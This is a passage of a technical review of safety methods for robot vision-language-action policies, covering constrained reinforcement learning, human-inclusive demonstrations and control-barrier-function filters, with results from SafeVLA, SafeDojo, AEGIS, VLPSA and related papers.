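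Achiam and colleagues proposed a method intended to keep the policy within the limit in every round. It allows only a small change to the policy at a time, estimates from recent data how each possible change would affect reward and cost, and picks the one with the highest estimated reward among those estimated to stay within the limit. If there is none, it makes a change chosen only to lower the cost. In their simulations, this kept the cost close to the limit throughout training. They also proved a bound on how far the cost can exceed the limit, but the bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)². With a discount factor γ of 0.99, that factor is 10,000, so the guarantee is of little use for a limit as small as 0.10.

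Later work made such methods easier to use. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) presented a simpler algorithm that performed better on simulated walking and running tasks. From 2023, researchers applied constraints to real legged robots, where limits on quantities such as joint torque can replace some hand-tuned penalties.

Penalties sometimes work better than limits. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) found fewer collisions with a fixed penalty, based on how far the policy violated stated safety properties, than with Lagrangian training. However, the experiments set the Lagrangian limit to the average cost reached with a simpler penalty. Lagrangian training reduces the penalty's weight when the cost is below the limit, so it put little pressure on the policy to reduce collisions further, whereas a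 fixed penalty keeps pushing the cost down. If fewer collisions are always better, this favours a fixed penalty or a much lower limit.

### SafeVLA

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied Lagrangian training to a VLA model. Their simulated robot moves through furnished homes and has to find an object, pick one up, or do both ("fetching"). They used 150,000 generated interiors and a library of 800,000 objects.

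The cost covers five types of hazard:

- getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in a tight corner
- hitting something that the robot saw earlier but that is now out of view
- damaging fragile objects close to the one it is handling
- knocking down something precariously placed, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove

Each violation counts as 1, whatever its type. The limit is a fifth of the total that the same model reached when trained for success alone, so it is based on how badly an unconstrained robot behaved rather than on what a householder would accept. For finding objects, the limit is about 2.3 violations per attempt.

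The robot started from SPOC, a model trained by imitation. The main comparisons were with FLaRe, which trains SPOC further with reinforcement learning to increase task success, and with a version of FLaRe that subtracts the costs from the reward. Each table cell gives the success rate and the average cost per attempt.

| Training | Finding | Picking up | Fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (SPOC) | 43.0%; 13.5 | 86.0%; 10.3 | 14.0%; 14.0 |
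| Success only (FLaRe) | 82.2%; 12.4 | 91.2%; 7.1 | 60.5%; 43.4 |
| FLaRe with a penalty | 75.0%; 4.8 | 91.8%; 7.5 | 45.0%; 18.2 |
| Lagrangian (SafeVLA) | 86.5%; 1.9 | 92.8%; 0.4 | 63.7%; 8.1 |

Training for success alone made the robot much better at fetching but tripled the damage, as expected when the reward does not account for damage. The penalty made no useful difference to picking up, and in fetching it reduced damage but also lowered the success rate. Lagrangian training gave the best results on all three tasks. Zhang and colleagues also tried several fixed penalty weights, and none that met the limit achieved as high a success rate as Lagrangian training.

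Their headline figure, an 83.58% reduction in cost compared with FLaRe, refers to the total over the three tasks. Even after that reduction, the robot committed about eight violations per fetching attempt. (A second table in the paper gives the cost of fetching as 8.98 instead of 8.08. The limit for that task was probably around 8.7, so it is unclear whether the robot met it.)

The constraint was only part of the reason for the improvement. When the researchers trained the robot in simple one-room scenes without the hazards, the cost of finding objects rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and success fell to 64.5%. A limit on broken objects teaches a robot very little if there is nothing in the training scenes to break. (RoboPRO, which appears in the section on testing, provides further evidence on cluttered training scenes.)

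### What an average can hide

A single limit on all harms combined lets a robot offset more of one kind with less of another. Zhang and colleagues report that safety improved for all five types of hazard, which is true compared with the imitation model. Compared with FLaRe, however, contacts with dangerous equipment rose from 0.02 to 0.065 per attempt, while corner violations fell from 7.79 to 0.54. Equipment contacts were rare and the increase may be due to chance, but the training would not have corrected it, because it counted touching a lit stove the same as bumping into a wall. Designers can weight serious harms more heavily or limit them separately, though Zhang and colleagues leave weighting by severity to future work.

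To check for hazards outside the original list, the researchers also had GPT-4 examine the robots' unsafe behaviour and propose new categories, such as knocking objects down or spinning on the spot. The total cost in these categories was 11.1 for FLaRe and 0.5 for SafeVLA. However, the original five types already covered between 95% and 100% of the incidents in the new categories. SafeVLA had therefore mostly learned to avoid incidents it was already trained to avoid, so the result is little evidence of protection against unforeseen effects.

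Rare disasters are even harder to see in an average. Suppose one arm causes a harm of size 1 on one trip in ten, and another causes a harm of size 100 on one trip in a thousand. Both cause an average harm of 0.10 per trip. A risk-sensitive limit applies to the bad outcomes separately, for example by capping the average harm over the worst 1% of trips, called the conditional value at risk. This is 1 for the first arm and 10 for the second, because a tenth of the second arm's worst trips end in disaster. Such limits need a lot of data, since only ten of every thousand practice trips fall in the worst 1%. A disaster that never occurs in training also does not affect the figure.

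Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, replace the total cost with the worst moment of a run. They start with a safety margin, such as the distance to the vase minus five centimetres, that is positive when the robot is safe and negative when it breaks a constraint. A second network learns to estimate the smallest margin that will occur if the robot takes a given action and then behaves as safely as it can. If the estimate is comfortably positive, training optimises only the task reward. Otherwise it optimises only safety. A long stretch of careful movement therefore cannot offset a near miss. The estimate still averages over chance events, so it is not a true worst case for an arm that sometimes slips.

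In five simulated settings, the share of trials in which the robot completed the task without unsafe contact was 9 to 20 percentage points higher with this method than with SafeVLA's, and the cost was 21% to 74% lower. In fetching, that share was still only 49%.

### Robots that do too little

An arm can avoid breaking vases by never moving. In the two-route example, even the long route exceeds a limit of 0.04, so the best the arm can do is take the long route four times in five and stay still otherwise. A robot trained under too strict a limit may therefore hesitate, keep its distance from everything, or stop before it reaches its goal.

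*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a low average cost can mean either a safer path or an attempt that ended early, so it reports cost together with task completion and the length of each attempt. In one of SafeVLA's own tests, researchers scrambled the word order of the instructions. The success rate fell from 86.5% to 19.5%, but the cost also fell, from 1.85 to 1.29, so cost alone would make the robot look safer when it was failing most of its tasks.

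Tayal and Nambi produced a similar effect when they trained their safety network on collisions alone, without graded information about the robot's distance from obstacles. For a small wheeled robot, the cost fell from 6.9 to 2.8, but the hard success rate fell from 54% to 31%. They explain that the network could not identify which situations were merely close to danger, so training switched to safety too early.

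A robot is sometimes right to do little. Zhang and colleagues also gave their robots nearly impossible tasks. FLaRe's robot kept moving around clumsily and had an average cost of 71.7, while SafeVLA's robot often explored cautiously for a while and then stopped, with a cost of 2.2.

### Limits in unfamiliar scenes

A limit applies to the situations that occur in training, and once training ends, nothing adjusts the weight. Zhang and colleagues tested their finished policy with new colours, lighting and materials. For finding objects, the cost rose from 1.9 to between 2.5 and 3.2, above the limit of about 2.3 in every case. For fetching them, new colours raised the cost from 9.0 to 15.3. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as limited, and the robot did remain much safer than one trained for success alone, but a designer could not have guaranteed that it would stay within the limit when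 its surroundings looked different.

In a separate test on 81 other types of scene, including shops and hospitals, the policy's average cost was 1.0, compared with 10.5 for FLaRe, but the policy found the object in only 39% of attempts. There is very little evidence from outside simulation. The researchers ran the policy on a physical two-armed robot and published videos of it avoiding obstacles, but the paper gives no collision counts.

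The worst-moment method has so far been less affected by changes in appearance. In Tayal and Nambi's tests, new colours raised the cost for the wheeled robot from 14.6 to 22.6 with SafeVLA's method and from 6.9 to 7.8 with theirs. They suggest that their safety network gives lower estimates for unfamiliar images, which made the policy more cautious. They tested only in simulation, so it is not yet known whether the same happens with a real camera.

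### Practising in predicted video

Lagrangian training permits violations while the policy is still learning. SafeVLA's cost took about a million steps to fall below the limit. In simulation this does no harm, but somebody has to build the simulator, and real objects slip, bend and spill in ways it may not reproduce. *SafeDojo* (2026) presents an alternative in which the robot practises inside a world model, a learned network that predicts what the robot will sense after a given action. Each round of training has four steps:

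1. The policy proposes 16 sequences of actions for the same image and instruction.
2. The world model, adapted from the video generator Wan 2.2, predicts the images that each sequence would produce, eight small movements at a time.
3. One network scores the predicted images for success, and another estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each movement. The cost of a sequence is the average of its 16 highest probabilities, so a long safe stretch cannot hide a dangerous moment.
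4. The algorithm compares the 16 sequences with one another and makes those with high reward and low cost more likely. The weight on cost rises if their average cost exceeds 0.2 and falls if it is lower.

The world model and the safety network still have to learn what a collision looks like. For each group of four tasks, the researchers used 1,500 runs from a conventional simulator, half of them with collisions. To adapt the system to a real robot, they added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, so training did not require a real arm to hit anything.

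SafeDojo was compared with six alternatives on SafeLIBERO (from *VLSA*, 2025), a set of simulated table-top tasks with obstacles. Training used only layouts with an obstacle near the target object. The tests also included layouts with an obstacle further from the target, in the arm's path, as well as five tasks on real robot arms with a box in the way. The figures are hard success rates.

| Method | Approach | Obstacle near target | Obstacle in path | Real robot |
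|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Imitates collision-free demonstrations | 39.0% | 43.4% | 10% |
| AEGIS | Corrects commands as the robot runs | 28.5% | 30.5% | 16% |
| PPO | Reinforcement learning for success | 39.9% | 43.3% | 14% |
| SafeVLA | Lagrangian training without a world model | 45.0% | 49.5% | 36% |
| WMPO | World model, success only | 44.9% | 46.1% | 18% |
| WoVR | World model, success only | 37.6% | 44.0% | 22% |
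| SafeDojo | World model with a limit | 53.3% | 49.6% | 70% |

On the real robot, WoVR completed 66% of trials but only 22% without touching the box. SafeDojo completed 76%, and 70% without contact. Each method had only 50 trials, all with a box as the obstacle, but chance alone is unlikely to explain SafeDojo's lead of 34 percentage points over SafeVLA. In simulation, the lead was 8 points with familiar obstacle positions and close to zero with new ones. The world model appears to help mainly with layouts like those it was trained on.

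The limit itself may help less than the table suggests. When the researchers replaced the adjustable weight with a fixed one on one task, the hard success rate fell only from 48% to 46%, while ordinary success rose from 60% to 68%. The starting weight mattered far more. On the same task, the hard success rate was 38% with a starting weight of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. At the finished policy's cost, each round of training would lower the weight by about 0.005. Training lasts only 20 to 100 rounds, and 20 rounds would lower the weight by only 0.1, so designers still have to choose a good starting weight.

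The finished policy had a predicted cost of 0.10, within the limit of 0.2. But one network estimates this cost from another network's predictions, and *SafeDojo* states that a predicted cost within the limit does not establish that the robot meets the original limit in use. The cost also records only whether contact occurs, so brushing against a vase counts the same as smashing it. Prediction errors can accumulate over a long sequence, which makes the estimates less reliable for longer tasks.

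### Training data that include people

None of SafeVLA's five hazard types involves a person, and SafeDojo's cost counts only contact with obstacles. Adding a cost for hitting people would not help unless people appeared in the training scenes, because the cost would otherwise always be zero. Demonstrations by an operator who works alone also give the robot no examples of avoiding people.

In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded 10,563 demonstrations (164 hours) in which a person shares a table with two robot arms. In each of the 60 tasks, the person works with the robot, works beside it, or directs it by pointing. Operators steer the arms and pull them back whenever a collision is about to happen, and the method uses no penalty or limit.

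That instruction was essential. In an early version of a waste-sorting task, the operators only paused when the person reached across the table, and the trained policy often collided with the person. When the operators began to retreat instead, the policy learned to retreat too. The demonstrations had to show the right response as well as the person.

Song and colleagues trained two VLA models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, on about 200 demonstrations per task that included a person, and trained the same models on similar demonstrations without one. On tasks where the person and robot worked side by side, the data with people sharply reduced collisions and raised the success rate for both models. In two of these tasks, they counted how often the robot backed away when the person's arm entered its working area. π0.5 did so in all 92 cases, and GR00T N1.6 in 89% of 47 cases in one task and 95% of 63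 in the other. Even 92 cases without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of about 3%, which is high for a robot that works beside people all day.

The learned behaviour also extended somewhat beyond the training data. The demonstrations never showed two people at the table, but π0.5 still avoided a collision in 44 of 46 such cases. The two collisions happened when both people moved at the same time.

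Demonstrations with people can also make a robot wait when it should act. In one task, the robot had to put bread into whichever container a person pointed at. To stop it from starting too early, the demonstrators waited up to 30 seconds before pointing, and the trained policy then waited for as long as four minutes. When nobody was in the room, it still waited for someone to point, even though the written instruction named the container. Training on demonstrations both with and without people solved this problem and gave the highest success rates in both situations.

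## Constraint layers that correct commands while the robot runs

Training with limits or better demonstrations makes collisions rarer, but the finished policy can still output a command that drives the gripper into the vase. A constraint layer can change such a command before it reaches the motors. Control engineers call it a safety filter. It repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. Take the policy's command and the latest estimate of where the robot and the obstacles are.
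2. Work out whether the command would break a constraint.
3. If not, send the command on unchanged.
4. If so, send the nearest command that keeps the robot in the safe set.

A constraint layer needs nothing from the policy except its output, so engineers can add it to an existing VLA model without retraining. It also needs the locations of hazards and a model of how commands move the robot. Most of its failures come from errors in that information.

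### The condition that keeps the robot safe

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) sets out the theory behind most of these layers. The designer chooses a function h of the state x that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it, so the safe set is every state with h(x) ≥ 0. For the vase, h can be the distance between the gripper and the vase.

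The layer permits only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as a constant times h. The closer the robot is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach it. If some available command always meets this condition, h is a control barrier function (CBF). The layer chooses its command u by solving a small optimisation problem:

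minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

For most robots, dh/dt depends linearly on the command, so this is a quadratic program, which computers solve in about a millisecond.

A robot that starts safe stays safe because h would have to pass through zero before becoming negative. When h is zero, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0, so h cannot fall further. Nagumo proved in the 1940s that this requirement at the edge is enough to keep the robot in the safe set, provided h is smooth and not flat there. Applying a condition throughout the safe set makes the gripper slow down before it reaches the edge, whereas a rule that applied only at the edge would let it arrive at full speed and then require it to stop instantly. If a disturbance pushes the robot out of the safe set, h is negative and −α(h) is positive, so the layer has to move the robot back.

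Suppose the gripper is 0.10 m from the vase, the policy commands 0.5 m/s straight towards it, and α(h) = 2h. Approaching at speed v reduces h at the rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ 2h. The layer allows 0.2 m/s at first and 0.1 m/s once the gripper is 0.05 m away. If the policy keeps pushing, the distance follows

h(t) = 0.10 e^(−2t),

which is 1.4 cm after one second and 0.2 cm after two, but never zero. Sideways movement does not bring the gripper closer to the vase. If the command also includes 0.3 m/s to the left, the layer leaves that part alone, and the gripper can slide past.

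This calculation uses the estimated distance. If the vase is 3 cm nearer than the camera's estimate, the gripper touches it when the estimated distance is still 3 cm, after ½ ln(0.10/0.03), or about 0.6 seconds. By then the layer has slowed the gripper to 0.06 m/s, so the vase may survive, but the guarantee has failed. Subtracting a 3 cm margin from h would prevent the contact, but would also keep the gripper out of gaps it may need to enter.

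The factor in α is a design choice too. With α(h) = 10h, the gripper could keep its full 0.5 m/s until it was 5 cm from the vase. That interferes less with the task but leaves less time to correct a mistake. The example also assumes that the arm moves at exactly the commanded speed. Ames and colleagues extend the method to constraints that a command affects only indirectly, for example through acceleration.

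### Earlier layers for learning systems

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute a shield before learning starts, for systems that choose from a short list of actions. In its example, a controller opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre water tank, which must never overflow or run dry. Once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds, and it lets in up to 2 litres a second. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to 6 more litres could flow in before it can close.

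An algorithm finds such rules by treating the task as a game against the environment. Engineers supply a rough model of everything the environment might do. The algorithm finds the states from which the controller can avoid failure whatever the environment does within that model, and the shield allows only actions that keep the robot in those states. Each of these states has at least one allowed action, so the shield never blocks every action.

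A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace unsafe actions after the learner has chosen. If the shield replaces actions, the policy may never learn to avoid the unsafe ones, so the shield has to stay on after training. The guarantee holds only while the environment behaves in ways the model includes. The method also has to enumerate states, and while the water tank needed 602, an arm with seven joints and only 100 positions per joint has 100 trillion.

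Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, dealt with continuous commands and learned the effect of each command from data. Let c be a quantity that must stay below a limit C, such as how far a ball has moved towards a wall. A small neural network takes the current state and outputs a vector g that describes how strongly each part of the command a changes c:

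c_next ≈ c + g·a.

If at most one constraint matters at a time, the nearest safe command has a simple formula:

a_safe = a − λg, with λ = max(0, (g·a + c − C) / (g·g)).

The researchers trained the network on 1,000 episodes of random commands per task, then switched on the layer while a policy learned to steer a simulated ball or spaceship between walls. In ten training runs for each of four tasks, the policy never broke a constraint. When the researchers instead penalised the policy for approaching the walls, violations occurred at all six distances they tried. The count excludes the random episodes, which ended whenever the object crossed a limit. The walls were also simple and fixed, and the state already contained the object's position, whereas a robot that works from camera images has to find the obstacles first.

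### AEGIS: adding a layer to a VLA model

AEGIS, the system that *VLSA* introduced in December 2025, combines a control barrier function with image recognition. It cannot simply avoid every object, because the gripper has to touch the cup. It therefore picks one obstacle at the start of each attempt:

1. A vision-language model, GLM-4.5V, receives the instruction and a camera image and names the object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton.
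2. An object detector finds the named object in the image.
3. Depth measurements from two viewpoints turn that part of the image into a cloud of points in space. The software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, which may be errors, and keeps the largest remaining cluster.
4. The software encloses the cluster in the smallest possible ellipsoid. Another ellipsoid, of fixed size, encloses the gripper.

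The function h measures the gap between the two ellipsoids. The layer calculates this gap as the largest distance between the obstacle and a plane that touches the gripper's ellipsoid and separates it from the obstacle. The layer then solves the quadratic program 20 times a second. Each solution takes about 0.36 milliseconds, less than 2% of the time needed for a full control step.

SafeLIBERO, the benchmark mentioned in the previous section, comes from the same paper. It has 16 tasks, each with two obstacle arrangements, and 50 attempts per arrangement, for a total of 1,600 attempts. The researchers ran the VLA model π0.5 with and without AEGIS. The figures below are for the full action space, in which the policy controls the gripper's position and orientation.

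| Group of tasks | Collision-free, π0.5 alone | Collision-free, with AEGIS | Task success, π0.5 alone | Task success, with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied layouts | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Varied goals | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Varied objects | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long tasks | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

The layer quadrupled the share of attempts without a collision. Task success also rose, partly because π0.5 on its own often knocked an obstacle in front of the object it was meant to pick up. On long tasks, however, success fell by 8 percentage points. On a real arm, AEGIS avoided obstacles that the unaided policy hit, but the published results of these trials are videos without counts.

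### Why a proved guarantee leaves collisions

*VLSA* includes a proof that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, but about 31% of attempts with AEGIS still had a collision. The proof applies only if the system has picked the right obstacle and the two ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper. It does not cover the rest of the arm.

The paper attributes most of the remaining collisions to perception. The vision-language model may name the wrong object, the detector may locate an object incorrectly, or the clean-up step may discard points that belong to it. Removing the outermost 20% of points could easily cut off the neck of a bottle. In other cases the forearm or elbow hits the obstacle while the gripper avoids it.

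The corrections can also carry the arm to places that rarely occurred in the policy's training data, such as high above the table, where the policy may behave erratically and never return to its task. *VLSA* reports this as a cause of failed tasks, not of collisions, though an erratic arm is presumably also more likely to hit something with a part the layer doesn't guard.

Later experiments help to separate these causes. Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, reran AEGIS on SafeLIBERO with a different vision-language model and found almost the same collision rate, 30.8%. A similar layer that guarded only the gripper had collisions in 31.3% of attempts. Guarding the wrist and forearm too, with five ellipsoids in total, lowered the rate to 25.2%. When the layer received the hazard's exact shape and position from the simulator,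 guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper lowered the rate from 21.9% to 14.4%.

So perception errors account for roughly 10 percentage points, and the wrist and forearm for another 6 to 7. The remaining 14 points must have other causes. The elbow and upper arm still had no ellipsoids, and the layer only approximates how each link moves when the gripper does.

Many of the remaining collisions are also minor, because SafeLIBERO counts an attempt as a collision if the obstacle moves more than a millimetre. In a collision, the obstacle moved a median of 148 mm without a constraint layer and 33 mm with all five ellipsoids.

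### Guarding the whole arm and the object it holds

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, replaced the single ellipsoid with a map of all the occupied space around the robot. They compute h by solving Poisson's equation, which also describes the steady temperature in a room heated throughout, with its walls kept at zero degrees. The obstacle surfaces correspond to the walls, so h is zero on them and positive in free space. This works for obstacles of any shape, without anyone having to name them. The system must still identify the objects the robot may touch and remove them from the map.

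The layer applies the barrier condition at hundreds of points spread over the arm. It enlarges the obstacles by the spacing between these points so that nothing can slip between them. When the gripper picks up an object, the layer adds points around it. In the example, this would protect the vase from the cup as well as from the gripper.

| Layer on π0.5 | Collision-free | Task success | Hard success rate |
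|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA, held object unguarded | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

These figures also come from SafeLIBERO, but Wilkinson and colleagues changed the test. They told AEGIS which object was the obstacle, ran every controller at 100 steps a second, and ignored contacts in which the visible shapes did not overlap and the obstacle stayed put. Their results for AEGIS are therefore not directly comparable with the original ones. (SafeDojo's comparison, in the previous section, gave AEGIS a hard success rate of only about 30%.)

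VLPSA had a third as many collisions as AEGIS, and most of the improvement came from guarding the held object. But it completed no more tasks safely, because many attempts that would have ended in a collision failed in other ways. AEGIS finishes more tasks, so it may be the better choice if the obstacle is a cardboard box, but an unfinished task is usually less harmful than knocking over a full glass next to a laptop.

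In the tasks with varied objects, VLPSA's success rate was 39.0%, compared with 49.5% for the policy without a layer. After a correction, the policy sometimes tried to pick up an object that the layer blocked it from touching. In other attempts, the arm needed to take a long detour while carrying something, but the policy did not plan one.

Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles that the cameras did not capture, objects that slipped in the gripper, and the simulator's contact shapes, which extend beyond the visible ones.

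*Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators*, an earlier 2026 paper on the same kind of layer, also provides some evidence from a real arm. When a user deliberately steered the arm towards obstacles, h stayed positive at every guarded point. The arm also made more than 25 trips back and forth between two points in under four minutes, so the layer did not slow it severely.

The VLPSA team trained π0.5 on 430 demonstrations of putting a banana in a bowl, none with obstacles. On a cluttered table, the policy alone hit several objects, while the policy with the layer finished without touching any. In another trial, the policy with the layer completed the task twice while a person and a ball kept entering the workspace. These results are from individual trials, without a count of successes over many runs, and they relied on two laser scanners and two stereo cameras around the table.

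Speed sets a further limit. The map updates 40 times a second, so a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 5 cm between updates. A fast enough hand could also require the arm to retreat faster than its motors can move it.

### Following obstacles that move

AEGIS locates the obstacle once, at the start. If somebody then moves it, the layer still keeps the robot away from the obstacle's old position. Agarwal and Raghunathan found that the layer kept 82% of its reduction in collisions when the hazard moved 2.5 cm from a fixed position estimate, but only 28% at 5 cm.

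Agarwal and Raghunathan's layer follows the hazard with optical flow, a technique that tracks small patches of an image from one frame to the next. Every five control steps, it shifts the ellipsoid by the distance the patches have moved. In six simulated conditions, five with a hazard moving at 5 cm per second, collisions occurred in 27.3% of attempts with this layer, compared with 65.6% for π0.5 alone and 35.7% for AEGIS. The hard success rate rose from 29.4% to 50.4%, while ordinary task success hardly changed.

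Re-detecting the hazard at regular intervals worked no better than leaving its estimated position fixed. To avoid confusing one object with another, the software rejected new positions too far from the last accepted one, so it also rejected correct positions after a large movement.

In tests on a real arm, a person carried the hazard across the arm's path by hand. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 attempts with the layer and 11 of 16 without it. It completed 11 of the tasks with the layer and 13 without it. The layer still depends on a vision-language model to choose the hazard. In 6 of 624 simulated attempts, the model gave a plausible but wrong name, so the layer guarded the wrong object.

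Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid that step in *Your Model Already Knows*. A VLA model contains many attention heads, parts of the network that weight some areas of an image more than others. The researchers found one head in π0.5 that reliably concentrates on the object the policy is about to reach for. Their layer reads this head at every step, exempts that object and treats everything else as an obstacle. If no object clearly stands out, it exempts nothing. Reading the head takes less than a millisecond because the policy has already done most of the calculation.

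The researchers added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO and compared their attention-guided layer with one that received the obstacle's exact position from the simulator but never updated it. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the policy collided in 76% of attempts without a layer, 71% with the fixed estimate and 27% with the attention-guided layer. When obstacles stood still, it collided in about 21% of attempts with the fixed estimate and 27% with the attention-guided layer. Part of that difference must come from perception, because the fixed estimate used the obstacle's exact position, which a real robot would not know. The attention-guided layer guards only the gripper, and Park and colleagues describe their h as a practical safety margin, not a formal guarantee.

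### Getting stuck

A constraint layer can keep the robot safe and still prevent it from finishing its task. Suppose the cup stands behind the open laptop and the policy always commands the gripper to move straight towards the cup. The layer slows the gripper in front of the screen until it barely moves. If the gripper drifts to the left, the policy's command pulls it back to the right, so it stays stuck. If the obstacle were a round vase instead, a small drift would be enough for the gripper to slide around it.

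In *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020), Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada proved that such resting points can occur even with a simple linear system and a single convex obstacle. They studied layers that combine a barrier function with a function that draws the robot towards its goal, and proposed a modified quadratic program that avoids resting points at the edge of the safe set. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) shows where all the resting points lie and how to remove them or confine them to a small area around the goal. These results assume a goal function in mathematical form, which a VLA model does not provide.

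Learned filters can have the same problem. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes failures in which an arm following a fixed plan jittered in front of an obstacle without getting past it.

The basic weakness is that these layers check only the next movement. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, make use of the fact that π0.5 plans ten movements at a time. The model starts from random numbers and refines them into a plan over ten rounds. After each round, the method predicts the gripper's path and checks that h never shrinks by more than a set fraction from one point to the next:

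h_next ≥ (1 − γ) h_now, with γ between 0 and 1.

If the path breaks this condition anywhere, the method makes the smallest change to the whole plan that satisfies the condition, and the model continues refining the corrected plan. The gripper can therefore start turning while the vase is still several movements away, and the model can adapt the rest of its plan to the change.

On SafeLIBERO, English and colleagues' method avoided collisions in 82.8% of attempts and completed the task in 81.6%. AEGIS, with control of position only, managed 77.9% and 68.1%. English and colleagues took the obstacle positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find them with cameras, so the collision figures do not show that planning ahead is safer. The gain of more than 13 points in task success is harder to attribute to perception alone. It was largest on long tasks, where AEGIS had done worst.

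### When constraints conflict

With several obstacles, the layer needs a command that satisfies all the constraints at once. If nothing else moves and the arm can stop immediately, standing still always works, because it brings the arm no closer to anything. If an obstacle moves, there may be no such command. Suppose a hand 5 cm to the left of the gripper approaches at 0.3 m/s, and the vase stands 4 cm to the right. With α(h) = 2h, the constraint for the hand requires the gripper to move right at 0.2 m/s or more, and the constraint for the vase allows at most 0.08 m/s. If the arm can't move up or back, no command satisfies both.

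For some systems, mathematicians can rule out such conflicts in advance. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) gives conditions under which upper and lower limits on several quantities can always be met at the same time. *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025) finds that two of a quadrotor drone's constraints can conflict only when the obstacle lies exactly in line with the rotors' thrust. The controller must then relax one constraint, but the drone can leave that position immediately. There is no comparable result for a robot arm working at a cluttered table while people reach across it.

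Designers therefore have to decide what the layer does when it finds no safe command, and existing systems differ:

- Agarwal and Raghunathan's layer sends the policy's original command and logs the event. This keeps the robot going, but it switches off the protection just when the robot may be closest to a collision.
- The attention-guided layer makes an emergency stop, which is sensible on an empty table but can spill a full cup or leave the arm in the path of the hand.
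- In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a separate policy trained only for safety takes over.

None of these choices reflects that the hand matters more than the vase. A designer could build in that priority by letting the layer relax the vase constraint, with a large penalty in the optimisation, while keeping the hand constraint strict. VLPSA already relaxes the requirement to follow the policy's path in this way, but it treats all obstacles equally.

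### Policies that can cope with corrections

A correction can leave a policy unable to complete its task, and better cameras and more complete models of the arm do not fix this. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with stationary hazards, the share of attempts that avoided the hazard but did not complete the task rose from 1.5% without a layer to 21.9% with one that guarded the gripper, wrist and forearm.

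One response is to let the layer only brake the arm along the path the policy has chosen, so that the arm stays in familiar positions. However, as *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out, an arm that can only be braked cannot get around an obstacle that blocks its path. That paper instead trains the policy on demonstrations that complete the same task along different paths, so that the policy can continue from wherever the layer has moved the arm. *VLA-Stem* (2026) leaves the VLA model unchanged and adds a small learned module that steers around obstacles and is trained to return to the planned movement. The module improved collision-free success in simulation and on a real robot, though it received obstacle positions as a few numbers instead of extracting them from images.

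Another response, used in *Turning Safety into Competence*, is to train the policy with the same layer that will correct its commands in use. Commands that trigger a correction tend to lead to poor results, so the policy learns strategies that rarely need one.

The corrections can also serve as training data, as in *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). In one example, a simulated robot has to put an onion in a bowl without disturbing some bottles. With AEGIS, corrections between steps 40 and 88 pushed the arm away from the bottles, but the arm never recovered, and time ran out at step 309. The researchers then recorded what a layer would have corrected, without applying the corrections, and retrained the policy on selected records. The new policy finished the task at step 189 with the layer switched off. However, a policy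 that runs without a layer has no safety guarantee, so on a real robot it would be safer to leave the layer on and use the retrained policy to reduce how often the layer has to act.

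## Preventing spills, breakages and other effects that are hard to write as geometry

The constraint layers described so far keep the arm a certain distance from other objects. An arm carrying a full cup 40 centimetres above an open laptop can satisfy such a constraint, but a spill would still ruin the laptop. The same path is harmless if the arm is carrying a dry sponge. The constraint needed therefore depends on what the arm is holding and what lies underneath, and a distance between two surfaces captures neither. Other effects are hard to express as a forbidden region at all. For example, whether sweets fall out of an open bag depends on how the bag folds, where the sweets lie and how fast the arm lifts, and nobody has a practical formula for that.

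Researchers have tried two ways to prevent these effects. One is to have a language model list the hazards and then convert each into a region or limit that a constraint layer can enforce. The other is to train a network on images of failures so that it learns which movements lead to them.

### Turning common sense into regions and limits

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a "semantic safety filter" of the first kind. Before the arm moves, software combines 50 to 200 camera images with depth measurements into a three-dimensional map and labels each object. The system then prompts the language model GPT-4o with one narrow question at a time, such as whether it is unsafe for the cup of water to be above, under or around the laptop, whether the arm should move more cautiously near the laptop, or whether the gripper may rotate. It repeats the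 question about each spatial relation several times and takes the majority answer.

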